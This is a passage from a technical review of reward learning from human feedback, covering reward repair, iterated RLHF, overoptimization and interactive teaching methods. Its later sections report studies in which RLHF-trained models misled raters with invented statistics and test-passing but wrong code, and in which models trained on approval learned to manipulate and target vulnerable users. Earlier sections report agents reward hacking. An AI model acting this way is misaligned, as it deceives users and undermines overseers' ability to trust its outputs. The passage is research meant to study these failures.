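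Lee and colleagues also varied the timing of the questions while keeping the total fixed. Asking more of them early or late made little difference on most tasks. Together with the Pong result, this suggests that feedback has to continue during training but its exact schedule matters less.

Researchers still use these teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) adapts them to feedback that labels a single clip good or bad. However, none of the six teachers changes its objective.

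### Repairing a written reward

Learning a reward from comparisons alone throws away whatever the designer already knew. In Preference-Based Reward Repair, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues keep the designer's proxy and learn a correction, g, for each transition from one state to the next:

repaired reward = proxy reward + g

The correction, g, starts at zero. In each round, the program trains a policy on the repaired reward and records some of its runs, along with runs of a reference policy, which might imitate a few human demonstrations. A teacher compares runs from the two policies, and the program refits g to all the comparisons so far. The reference policy doesn't have to perform well, because it only provides a contrast that shows what the trained policy is doing wrong.

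Suppose the proxy scores a bad trajectory 10 and a preferred one 6. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the teacher's preference then has a probability of 1.8%. A correction of −8 on the transition that makes the bad trajectory bad lowers its score to 2 and raises that probability to 98.2%. Adding 8 to the preferred trajectory's score would raise the probability by the same amount, because the formula depends only on the difference between the two scores.

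The program chooses between these corrections by minimising a loss with three parts:

loss = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

L_pref is the usual penalty for answers with a low predicted probability. Either correction lowers it from 4.02 to 0.02 here. L⁺ applies to pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly, and penalises the square of the total correction to each trajectory. L⁻ applies to pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, and penalises only the correction to the preferred trajectory. For this pair, adding 8 to the preferred trajectory would contribute 64 to L⁻, while subtracting 8 from the bad one would contribute nothing.

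The choice affects what the agent tries next. Suppose a third trajectory, which the teacher has never seen, scores 8 on the proxy. After the subtraction, the scores are 2, 6 and 8, so the agent tries the third. If the program had instead raised the preferred trajectory's score to 14, the agent would have copied that one and might never have tried the third. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that in a simple case of this kind, with noiseless answers, one comparison is enough to find the best of n options. Comparing random pairs takes n/2 comparisons on average.

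This works well when the proxy overrates bad behaviour, but it can fail when the proxy underrates good behaviour. For example, a fourth trajectory might be the best of all but score only 5 on the proxy. When the teacher confirms that the third trajectory is better than the reference policy's, the proxy already ranks them that way, so the program changes nothing and the agent never tries the fourth. To reduce this bias, the program sets λ₁ and λ₂ to 10 divided by the number of pairs that the proxy ranked correctly, so both usually shrink as comparisons accumulate.

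### Tests of reward repair

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on four tasks with proxies that lead to reward hacking. A simulated teacher answered all the questions.

| Task | What goes wrong under the proxy | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | The proxy omits political cost, so strict rules continue when few people are infected | Imitates governments' real strategies | 6,241 |
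| Insulin for a diabetic patient | The agent saves money at the expense of the patient's health | Imitates a few demonstrations by an automatic controller | 1,521 |
| Highway traffic | Cars block the on-ramp | Imitates a few demonstrations by a model of human driving | 361 |
| Watering tomatoes on a grid | The agent stays at a sprinkler that makes dry tomatoes look watered | Waters only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

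The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch, keeping the agent close to the reference policy, and an earlier method of learning corrections. After two updates, reward repair did substantially better than all of them on three tasks, but only matched learning from scratch on the traffic task. With nine runs per method instead of three, reward repair had a statistically significant lead over every alternative at some point on the same three tasks. No alternative significantly outperformed it on any task once the comparisons had begun.

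It was also more stable. On the tomato task, learning from scratch produced policies that alternately improved and worsened as comparisons accumulated. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model had learned that visiting more tomatoes was better, so it rewarded every entry into a square with a tomato. The agent stayed at a single tomato and collected the reward repeatedly. The researchers could see these swings because they knew the true reward, but a real user wouldn't know it and might stop training on a bad round.

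Both the reference policy and the new loss contributed. With L_pref alone, the program raised the reward of the tomatoes that the reference policy watered, and the agent neglected the others. A randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as the original ones, which suggests that the contrast mattered more than the quality of the reference policy.

The proxy did have to contain some information. On the tomato task, the method failed to repair a reward function that was a random neural network. The method also did worse on this task when the researchers doubled the noise in the teacher's answers. With the noise doubled, a teacher that would have been right about a given pair 90% of the time is right only 75% of the time. On the insulin task, performance deteriorated when the researchers trained a policy on the repaired reward for much longer than they had during the repair. A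 repaired reward may therefore need further checks whenever someone optimises it harder.

### The gap between the proofs and the tests

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that the total regret of one version of their method grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors. With four times as many rounds, the bound on total regret roughly doubles, so the bound on average regret per round roughly halves. The proof assumes that a trajectory's true return is a weighted sum of known features. It also requires explicit exploration, in which the program compares the two plausible policies it is most uncertain about whenever the agent and the reference policy don't differ enough to be informative.

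Finding those policies is intractable in large environments with complicated rewards, so the tested version skips this step. The square-root result therefore doesn't apply to the tested version.

Another theorem, for the version without explicit exploration, guarantees that once the agent's policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. But the theorem assumes noiseless answers based on regret, and the simulated teacher gave noisy answers based on return. It also requires the teacher to compare every trajectory that one policy could produce with every trajectory that the other could. Even when these conditions hold, the guarantee is only as strong as the reference policy, so it is very weak when that policy is random. The evidence for the tested version therefore comes mainly from the experiments.

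### Bounded corrections and explained complaints

In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) also add a learned correction to an existing reward, which can be a designer's guess, code from a language model or a reward learned from demonstrations. They use the ordinary comparison penalty, without a reference policy. They rescale the existing reward, then limit the correction at each step to between −1 and 1.

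Starting from a designer's rough reward made learning much less sensitive to mistakes. On a button-pressing task where a simulated teacher gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, agents that started this way succeeded 98.8% of the time, compared with 16% for agents that learned from comparisons alone. With 15% wrong answers, the rates fell to 46% and 2.3%. Cao and colleagues also trained policies in simulation and ran them on a physical robot arm. After 800,000 training steps, their method succeeded 95% of the time on the hardest task, while PEBBLE never succeeded. A program supplied the comparisons for both methods.

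The limit on corrections could prevent the method from fixing a serious loophole in the starting reward. If the loophole earns 3 per step and proper behaviour earns 0, the largest possible corrections leave them at 2 and 1, so the loophole still earns more. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who tested this method as one of the alternatives to their own, emphasise a different problem. On the tomato task, the starting reward sent the agent to the sprinkler, so the teacher saw only runs past the few tomatoes on the way there. The program raised the reward for those tomatoes and never learned about the rest. They suspect that the method succeeded on robot tasks because the starting rewards already led the agent towards its goal.

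In *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification*, Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) ask users for complaints instead of comparisons. Their method, ITERS, shows the user the ten runs that score highest under the current reward. The user marks a stretch of bad behaviour and explains which feature, actions or rule makes it bad. The program then creates 10,000 variations of that stretch, keeping the part identified in the explanation and randomising the rest. It trains a network on these variations to predict how often the user has complained about similar behaviour, and adds a penalty to the reward that grows with the number of complaints.

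The explanations let agents learn a lot from a few complaints. In one test, an agent turned on the spot forever because moving forward lost it points and turning did not. An average of 3 marked stretches corrected it. It took about 4 to stop an agent from ordering stock too often, but 123 to stop a simulated car from changing lanes too often, because the car could do that in many more ways.

Those figures come from a simulated user who gave unusually good explanations. For the stock problem, the user's explanation was the missing rule that no more than five orders be placed in a week. Someone who could state that rule could have added it to the reward by hand. Gajcin and colleagues also tested several penalty strengths, and the weakest failed to correct the behaviour in the time allowed. They left a study with real users to future work.

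### Whether people could supply the answers

When every method learns from the same simulated teacher, differences in how much feedback the methods need, or how steadily they improve, come from the methods themselves. A few studies have checked whether the results hold with human teachers. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that one method's average score across seven datasets was 78.6 with simulated answers and 75.5 with human ones. Most scores barely changed, but on one walking dataset the score fell from 108.1 to 90.8.

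Cao and colleagues' method again learned faster than PEBBLE when five volunteers answered 400 questions about a robot opening a window. But the screen displayed each clip's total reward as a guide, so the volunteers' answers may partly reflect that reward instead of their own judgment.

Human teachers may make mistakes at close to the rate that harms learning. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), they gave wrong answers 5% to 10% of the time. Simulated mistakes at that rate did little harm in most games but considerable harm in Montezuma's Revenge. The 10% error rate of the mistaken teacher in *B-Pref* is therefore realistic. In Cao and colleagues' button-pressing test, a 10% error rate was tolerable, but 15% cut the success rate by more than half.

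The number and length of the comparisons could be a bigger obstacle. On every task except the insulin one, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had their simulated teacher compare whole runs, because earlier research suggested that people don't judge short clips by their total reward. But whole runs are harder for a person to compare. A single round of the pandemic task has 6,241 pairs, which would take 104 hours at one minute per pair. These pairs come from only 158 runs, so an expert might do better to rank the runs, but the researchers didn't test this.

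Some human errors also follow a pattern, which makes them harder to simulate. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) notes that people who score an agent as it acts are inconsistent over time. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers people who judge a clip by what they expect the agent to do next. Suppose a clip ends in a risky position that a skilled player would win. Someone who assumes skilled play will prefer it to a clip that ends in a safe position. If the agent would lose from the risky position more than half the time, learning from that preference makes the agent worse. A simulated teacher that adds up the rewards within a clip never makes this error.

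A single simulated teacher does not represent a group of people. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used only simulated answers in its main experiments. It suggests that crowd-sourced answers may contain several conflicting sets of preferences, which its algorithms might struggle to capture.

Researchers could build some of these patterns into simulated teachers, but it would be harder to simulate someone who has no settled preference yet. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on psychological research to argue that people often form preferences on the spot, influenced by the wording of the question. A simulated teacher needs a reward function to produce its answers, and in these cases the person may not have one.

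## Language models trained in repeated rounds of feedback

Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Many of the judgements they use come from real people, who may not have a settled preference to report. RLHF follows the loop that Christiano and colleagues built for robots and games, but developers usually run its steps one after another instead of at the same time.

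### Where a new round begins

In RLHF, the language model is the policy. The state is a user's request, called the prompt, together with the text written so far. Each action adds a token, which is a word or part of one, and a complete response is a trajectory. Training usually has four steps:

1. Developers train the model to imitate good example responses.
2. The model writes two responses to each of many prompts, and a rater picks the better one.
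3. Developers fit a reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its responses score higher on the reward model.

In step 4, developers usually subtract a penalty that discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point:

reward = score − λ × log(π / π₀)

Here π is the current model's probability of giving the response, and π₀ is the step 1 model's. The average of log(π / π₀) over the current model's responses is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far training has moved a model. The penalty can be small. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, λ is 0.01 for the smaller models, so a response that has become a million times as probable loses about 0.14 points.

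Each new round starts again from step 2 with responses from the latest model. Without new rounds, training keeps raising the score from a reward model that was fitted to responses the current model may no longer give.

### Refreshed judgements at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that Anthropic's reward models became less reliable at high scores. The researchers suspected that the data contained too few good responses. So they had crowdworkers compare responses from their best policy, added these comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and repeated the process. Because RLHF makes a model's responses less varied, they collected responses from several stages of training at once.

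Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting model to one trained without refreshed data, but it had also been trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled comparison of two 52-billion-parameter models. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other learned from the same number of comparisons, divided equally among responses from early models, responses that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and responses from later rounds of RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on the mixed data.

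This is good evidence for refreshing the data, since real people judged the result and the amount of data was equal. But the later responses were also better, and the experiment can't separate the effect of their quality from the effect of refreshing the data. A dataset of equally good responses from another source might have worked as well.

Better responses are also harder to compare. The final reward model agreed with raters on 74% of comparisons between early responses, but only 67% of comparisons between responses from the later rounds.

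One fault came from the question raters answered. When crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful responses, they had to choose the more harmful of two responses. The reward model therefore learned what to avoid, but little about how to handle a harmful request well. Some early policies recommended therapy whenever a user expressed displeasure. More of these comparisons would not have supplied the missing information. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by training on more prompts that called for helpfulness, and planned to ask raters for the best response instead.

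Meta collected human comparisons of model responses every week, more than 1.4 million in all, and trained five successive versions of its chat model. According to *Llama 2*, a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of response, so Meta gathered new comparisons of its latest models' responses before training each version.

A new round can also undo earlier progress. Meta trained the third version only on responses from the second, and it became worse at writing rhyming poems. For later versions, Meta also included the best responses from all earlier ones, and says this fixed the problem.

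When GPT-4 judged the responses, the last version beat ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons. The result was much closer with human raters, who preferred the last version in 36% of comparisons and rated 31.5% as ties. Each version was trained on more data than the one before, and the last also used an additional training algorithm, so the improvement across versions doesn't show how much the refreshed data contributed.

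### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far a model can optimise a reward model before the true objective suffers. Their simulated teacher, a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained other reward models, most of them much smaller, on these labels. They then optimised against these models and took the gold model's score as the true reward.

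They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, in which the model writes n responses and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true reward followed a different curve for each method:

best-of-n: d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: d(a − b log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the reward model. For example, in best-of-n with a = 1 and b = 0.1, the true reward is 0.9 at d = 1, peaks at 2.5 when d = 5, falls to 1.9 at d = 7.5 and returns to zero at d = 10. Beyond that, the optimised responses are worse than the starting model's.

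For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. Reaching d = 5 would therefore take about 200 billion responses per prompt, so in practice nobody would get past the peak with these coefficients. With b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which takes only about 150 responses. Gao and colleagues found that b shrinks smoothly as the reward model gets larger. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

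They attribute b mainly to responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in the original comparisons, the reward model may give a high score to a rambling answer ten times as long as any of them. A new round would let raters reject it. By contrast, random errors in the reward model mostly lower a, and a new round doesn't remove that loss.

Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit of splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model. The true reward should rise by:

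b × d × log k

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single round of reinforcement learning brings the true reward back to zero at d = 7.4. Over the same total distance, two rounds would end with a true reward of 2.6, four with 5.1 and eight with 7.7. Each doubling of the rounds adds about 2.6, so each extra round adds less than the last. The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances covered in each round sum to the total. Gao and colleagues expected it to fail beyond some number of rounds, and left testing it to future work.

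### Four simulated rounds

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF on a policy with 410 million parameters. In each round, a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters judged responses to 1,000 prompts in place of human raters. The researchers varied what they carried over from one round to the next.

| Carried forward | Options | Result |
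|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All so far, a sample of fixed size, or only the latest | Keeping all of them worked best |
| Reward models | The latest alone, or several ways of combining it with earlier ones | Little difference with small reward models; combining helped more with larger ones |
| Policy | Restart from the step 1 model, continue from the latest policy, or blend earlier policies | Restarting was the most reliable |

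In the first round, the true reward collapsed to below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the step 1 model still had a positive true reward at that divergence. But the gains became small after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained whatever the researchers carried forward from one round to the next.

When training continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimized early, its responses became less varied, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Blending policies led to steady improvement on average but couldn't recover the worst runs. New judgements can therefore correct a reward model while leaving problems in the policy trained on the old one.

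Some of the improvement came from having more data, since a reward model trained on every comparison had four times as many by the end as in the first round. But training on fixed-size samples also gave much better results than the first round, so more data wasn't the only cause. A stricter test would compare four rounds with one round of the same total size. The first round was also small relative to Gao and colleagues' threshold of 2,000 comparisons, so it may have left unusual room for improvement.

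As with PEBBLE, keeping every comparison is safe here only because the teacher's preferences never change.

### Fresh or fixed comparisons

Most RLHF is still offline, according to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025): developers collect comparisons once and train on that fixed set. A popular offline method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model. As *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) explains, the policy itself implies a reward. Up to a constant for each prompt, that reward is:

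implied reward = λ × log(π / π₀)

DPO puts this expression for the reward into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the policy to make the raters' choices more probable. Suppose λ is 0.1, and training has made the preferred response ten times as probable as before and the rejected one a tenth as probable. The implied rewards then differ by 0.46, which gives the rater's choice a probability of 61%.

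Overoptimization also occurs in DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. It used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

The main argument for online data is that it covers what the current policy does. The training data for Christiano and colleagues' Pong agents lacked this coverage. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) recommends collecting data repeatedly, partly for this reason. But online data covers only what the policy writes. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that if the policy rarely gives a desirable response, raters will rarely have the chance to choose it.

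Simply collecting more offline comparisons brings slow gains. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a rough formula for the achievable improvement:

improvement ∝ √min(log M, K)

M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. If K is larger than log M, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises the improvement by only 41%. If K is smaller than log M, extra comparisons add nothing until developers raise K. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons very well. Its proof assumes that earlier answers didn't affect which pairs were compared, so it doesn't directly describe online collection.

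The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, by Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind. They trained models of 9 billion parameters on up to 200,000 comparisons and tested four ways of collecting the comparisons: all at the start, in large periodic rounds, continuously in batches of 64, and continuously with a program choosing the questions. In the last method, the policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the program asks about the pair on which a hundred small networks added to the reward model disagree most. Christiano and colleagues' experiments also chose pairs by the disagreement among several predictors. For a question about the sentiment of a sentence, the networks disagreed most about "positive" and "Neutral" and least about "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

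The last method used fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match offline training on 200,000. At one minute per comparison, that would save about 3,000 hours of rating. Asghari and colleagues also project that a million online comparisons would match a billion offline ones, but this is an extrapolation well beyond their data.

The tenfold saving depends on choosing good questions as well as on collecting answers continuously. It also required adding a small positive constant to every training signal, which prevented the eventual collapse in performance seen with earlier online methods. Asghari and colleagues used the same reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, as the rater and as the judge of the finished policies. A policy that learned to exploit that model's mistakes would therefore appear to have improved.

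### The case for a fixed dataset

*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes repeated rounds as effective but expensive and time-consuming, since raters have to return and developers have to retrain the reward model and the policy. With a fixed dataset, developers can inspect every judgement before training and compare several methods on the same data. The raters also finish before the policy starts to learn, so the policy can't influence their answers. Armstrong and colleagues were concerned about this influence when a reward is learned online.

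Offline training sometimes gives better results than online training. In *CroCo* (2026), offline DPO improved a 9-billion-parameter model on Danish tasks by about 0.6 points and held the gain. Online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting score and was much less stable. *CroCo* links this to the use of a reward model separate from the policy. The offline comparisons used the model's own responses, so they covered its behaviour at the start of training. An offline dataset may be enough if that behaviour doesn't change much during training.

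Developers can also get more information from the comparisons they already have. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) trains a preference model on a fixed dataset, then trains the policy on the probabilities that model predicts. A 55% preference therefore counts for less than an overwhelming one.

Training on new responses doesn't always require new ratings. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes HyPO, which learns preferences from a fixed dataset but uses fresh, unrated responses to limit how far the policy moves. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) suggests starting with plentiful offline data and then using a small amount of online feedback, for instance to adapt a general model to one user. This seems sensible when most people agree on the basics but differ on the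 details.

### Raters who approve wrong answers

Unlike the gold model in the simulated experiments, which is right by definition, human raters make mistakes, and training can make those mistakes more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using questions with known answers.

The researchers hired 35 people through the freelancing site Upwork to judge answers to questions about long passages. Many were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten university students with Python experience judged computer programs. The first group had three minutes per question and the second had ten, and both earned more for correct judgements. Each group judged output from 7-billion-parameter models before and after one round of RLHF, without knowing which version had produced it.

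| Task and training reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF | Rise in approval of all answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 |
| Passages, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 |

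The answers barely became more accurate. On the passages, the first reward model raised the raters' overall error rate from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

After RLHF, the models supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Their programs were harder to read and often passed the few tests that raters wrote. One wrong program passed all of its rater's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. Raters spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, so they weren't trying less hard.

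The time limits probably matter a lot, because a typical passage would take about 15 minutes to read in full, five times as long as the raters had. The programming reward was also a substitute for human feedback, based on the finding that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

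The passage experiments also weaken one argument for fixed data. Their reward models were trained on judgements that people had already made, so the policy never interacted with those raters. The policy still learned to mislead new raters, apparently because they had similar weaknesses to the original ones.

Later in 2024, Williams and Carroll's *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* trained models directly on simulated users' approval, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive these users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while treating everyone else appropriately. At that rate, someone who reads 20 randomly chosen conversations has a 67% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user, so the behaviour is hard to catch. Because the users were simulated, the experiment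 shows that training can teach models to find vulnerable users, but not how common such vulnerability is among real people.

### Whether another round helps

Another round of feedback can correct a fault that raters recognise. If the reward model gives rambling answers high scores but raters don't favour them, the raters' new comparisons will lower those scores. Wolf and colleagues' four rounds reduced this kind of error.

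If raters share the fault, the new judgements may reinforce it. Wen and colleagues' raters approved about 41% of wrong answers about the passages before the first round of RLHF and 65% after it. If developers then collected a second round of judgements from these raters, a reward model fitted to them would learn to treat these wrong answers as more likely right than wrong. In Williams and Carroll's simulations, manipulated users gave positive feedback, so collecting more of it would further reward manipulation.

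Neither experiment tested this prediction. Wen and colleagues ran only one round, while Wolf and colleagues ran four but used a teacher that no response could mislead. To test it, researchers would need to run several rounds with fallible human raters, using tasks with known answers that are hidden from the raters. People outside the training loop may also notice a fault, as users did before OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o in 2025.

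Developers can make the next round more useful by changing how people judge, for example by giving them more time or better tools. They can also ask people for decisions before the model does the work. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) does this for people who want a website but can't check the code. Its program breaks the project into small decisions, and for each one the user chooses or ranks options, or answers "don't know" or "don't care". The program then writes a detailed specification.

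They tested it on 37 websites, mostly with simulated users whose wishes were fixed in advance. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the specifications met 55% of the user's requirements, compared with 36% after an ordinary conversation and 46% for a coding tool that used the same model but asked no questions. Ordinary conversation also did worse than asking no questions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, though not with GPT-5. The benefit of consulting people therefore depended on giving them questions they could answer.

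## Studies of people giving feedback to learning agents

Most simulated teachers in earlier experiments judged the same behaviour by the same standard every time, and fatigue never affected their feedback. Human teachers get distracted and may expect more of an agent as it improves. Researchers designed several of the methods below to account for these habits.

### Rating an agent as it acts

In TAMER, a person trains an agent by watching it and pressing one button for good behaviour and another for bad. W. Bradley Knox's doctoral thesis, *Learning from human-generated reward* (2012), presents it as a way for people who can't program to teach an agent what they want. The agent learns a function Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the rating a person would give to action a in state s. It then takes the action with the highest predicted rating:

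action = argmaxₐ Ĥ(s, a)

Unlike most reinforcement learning methods, TAMER ignores future rewards, on the reasoning that people already consider an action's consequences when they rate it. For example, a Tetris player who sees a piece leave a hole will immediately give the move a low rating, even though the hole causes problems only later.

An agent that maximises the sum of its future ratings can also fail to finish its task if people give a lot of praise. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for each step towards a door and −0.5 for each step away from it. The agent could pace back and forth forever, gaining 0.5 on each round trip, instead of going through the door and ending the task. Knox calls this the "positive circuits" problem.

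*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that whether people praise or criticise an action depends partly on the agent's current policy. A trainer might praise a clumsy agent for one step in the right direction but say nothing when a skilled agent takes the same step. TAMER, by contrast, assumes that an action deserves the same rating throughout training.

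Their algorithm, COACH, treats a rating as an estimate of the action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the expected return if the agent takes action a and then follows its current policy. V is the expected return if it follows that policy from the start. Suppose turning left at a junction leads to a return of 10 and turning right to a return of 0. If the agent turns left 10% of the time, V is 1 and the advantage of turning left is 9. If it turns left 90% of the time, the advantage is only 1, and if it always turns left, the advantage is 0.

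A trainer whose ratings fell from 9 to 0 in this way would be judging advantage consistently. TAMER would conclude that turning left was a bad move after all, and might switch to another action that once earned a 5. COACH instead uses each rating to adjust the policy's parameters θ:

change in θ = learning rate × rating × ∇ log π(a | s)

A positive rating makes the action more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and a rating of zero changes nothing. Asking the person to compare two clips avoids part of the problem, because they judge both at the same time and presumably by the same standard.

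### More feedback is not always better feedback

A trainer's behaviour also depends on what the screen shows. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2013) asked volunteers to train a Tetris agent over the internet, as often as they liked for seven days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three displays and analysed data from 51 people.

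| Bar chart above the game | People | Amount of feedback | Lines cleared per game by the final agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | Baseline | 927 |
| The agent's score in each game | 16 | 165% more | 1,242 |
| The agent's uncertainty about each move | 19 | 390% more | 645 |

Both charts significantly increased the amount of feedback, but the experiment doesn't show that either chart changed the agent's performance, because the differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant. The group that gave by far the most feedback produced the agents with the lowest average score.

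Li and colleagues suspect that people were trying to improve whichever number they could see. The program measured uncertainty by comparing the current board with the three most similar boards that already had feedback, so rating any unfamiliar board lowered the uncertainty bar, even if the rating taught the agent nothing useful. People who saw this chart spread their feedback over a much wider range of boards, including some that probably didn't help the agent learn. Those who kept their feedback more focused trained better agents.

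Earlier researchers had made the agent deliberately choose bad moves whenever feedback became sparse, which also produced more feedback and worse performance. The amount of feedback is therefore a poor measure of how well people are teaching an agent.

### Pushing a robot arm

Someone standing next to a robot can correct it by pushing it. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective, whereas traditional controllers treat it as a disturbance and return to the original plan afterwards.

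Their robot scores a trajectory with a weighted sum of features, such as the arm's height above the table. When someone pushes the arm, the program bends the rest of the planned trajectory in the direction of the push. It then compares the features of the two trajectories and updates the weights:

new weights = old weights + α × (features of the bent trajectory − features of the planned one)

The learning rate α controls the size of the update. The robot replans with the new weights, so one push can change the rest of the task. In a user study, learning from pushes improved the robot's performance and reduced people's effort.

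People find it hard to change only one thing when they push a robot's arm. Suppose a robot is carrying a mug too high, and someone pushes its arm down by 10 centimetres but also moves it 4 centimetres closer to a laptop. With α = 0.1, the weight on staying low rises by 1, and the weight on keeping away from the laptop falls by 0.4. The person then has to correct the robot again to undo the change to the laptop weight.

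In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), the same group had the program infer which single feature the person most likely meant to change, and update only that feature's weight. In the example, that feature would be the arm's height. Participants taught the robot better this way than when it updated every weight, especially when the task required changing several features. Someone who wants two changes now has to make at least two pushes, but those pushes no longer undo each other.

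### What the timing of a correction reveals

A correction also shows when a person decided the robot had gone wrong. In *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) turn this timing into comparisons. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a block towards the wrong spot, and someone stops it after four seconds and guides it elsewhere. The program records that the guided motion was better than what the robot had planned to do next. It also assumes that the situation got steadily worse before the person stepped in, so it ranks each moment in that period above the one after it.

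Wang and Fitzgerald tested two kinds of comparison on 876 corrections that 120 people had made to a robot arm as it moved objects. Comparisons between the guided and planned motions were better for inferring the intended destination. Comparisons between earlier moments were better for predicting when the person would intervene, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds instead of 1.2. A method that used both kinds performed well on both tasks, including for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

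Assuming instead that the robot's behaviour improved to a peak and then got worse worked less well on both tasks. These tests show that the timing of a correction contains useful information. They do not show that a robot can use it to behave better, because Wang and Fitzgerald trained the models with the correct destinations and did not retrain a robot on the results.

### Asking about what the person neglected

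People also overlook things when they demonstrate a task. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the mug upright and away from a laptop but ignore how close it comes to another person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use an earlier method to detect which relevant features the demonstrations neglected. They then have the person compare pairs of trajectories instead of giving more demonstrations, because the person has already struggled to convey those features by demonstrating.

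Before asking anything, the program adjusts its belief about each feature's weight. This starting belief, or prior, is a normal distribution with a mean and a precision (1 divided by the variance), so higher precision means more confidence.

| Feature | Mean | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Kept from the demonstrations | Kept from the demonstrations |
| Neglected | 0 | 0, so the mean has no influence |
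| Irrelevant to the task | 0 | Higher when a language model is more confident that the feature is irrelevant |

An invented example shows why the program discards what it learned about neglected features. Suppose the true weight on distance from the other person is 0.5, but careless demonstrations give an estimate of 0 with a precision of 100. If the person's first few answers give an estimate of 0.5 with a precision of 25, the combined estimate is (100 × 0 + 25 × 0.5) / 125 = 0.1. With the adjusted prior, the same answers give an estimate of 0.5.

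The program then chooses questions by information gain. Nearly all of its remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so it tends to pick trajectories that differ on them.

It also explains each question, for example by telling the person that it is uncertain about distance to the laptop and asking them to focus on that. When it applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the answer, it counts only the neglected features, so the difference in return becomes:

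β × (sum over neglected features of weight × (value in A − value in B))

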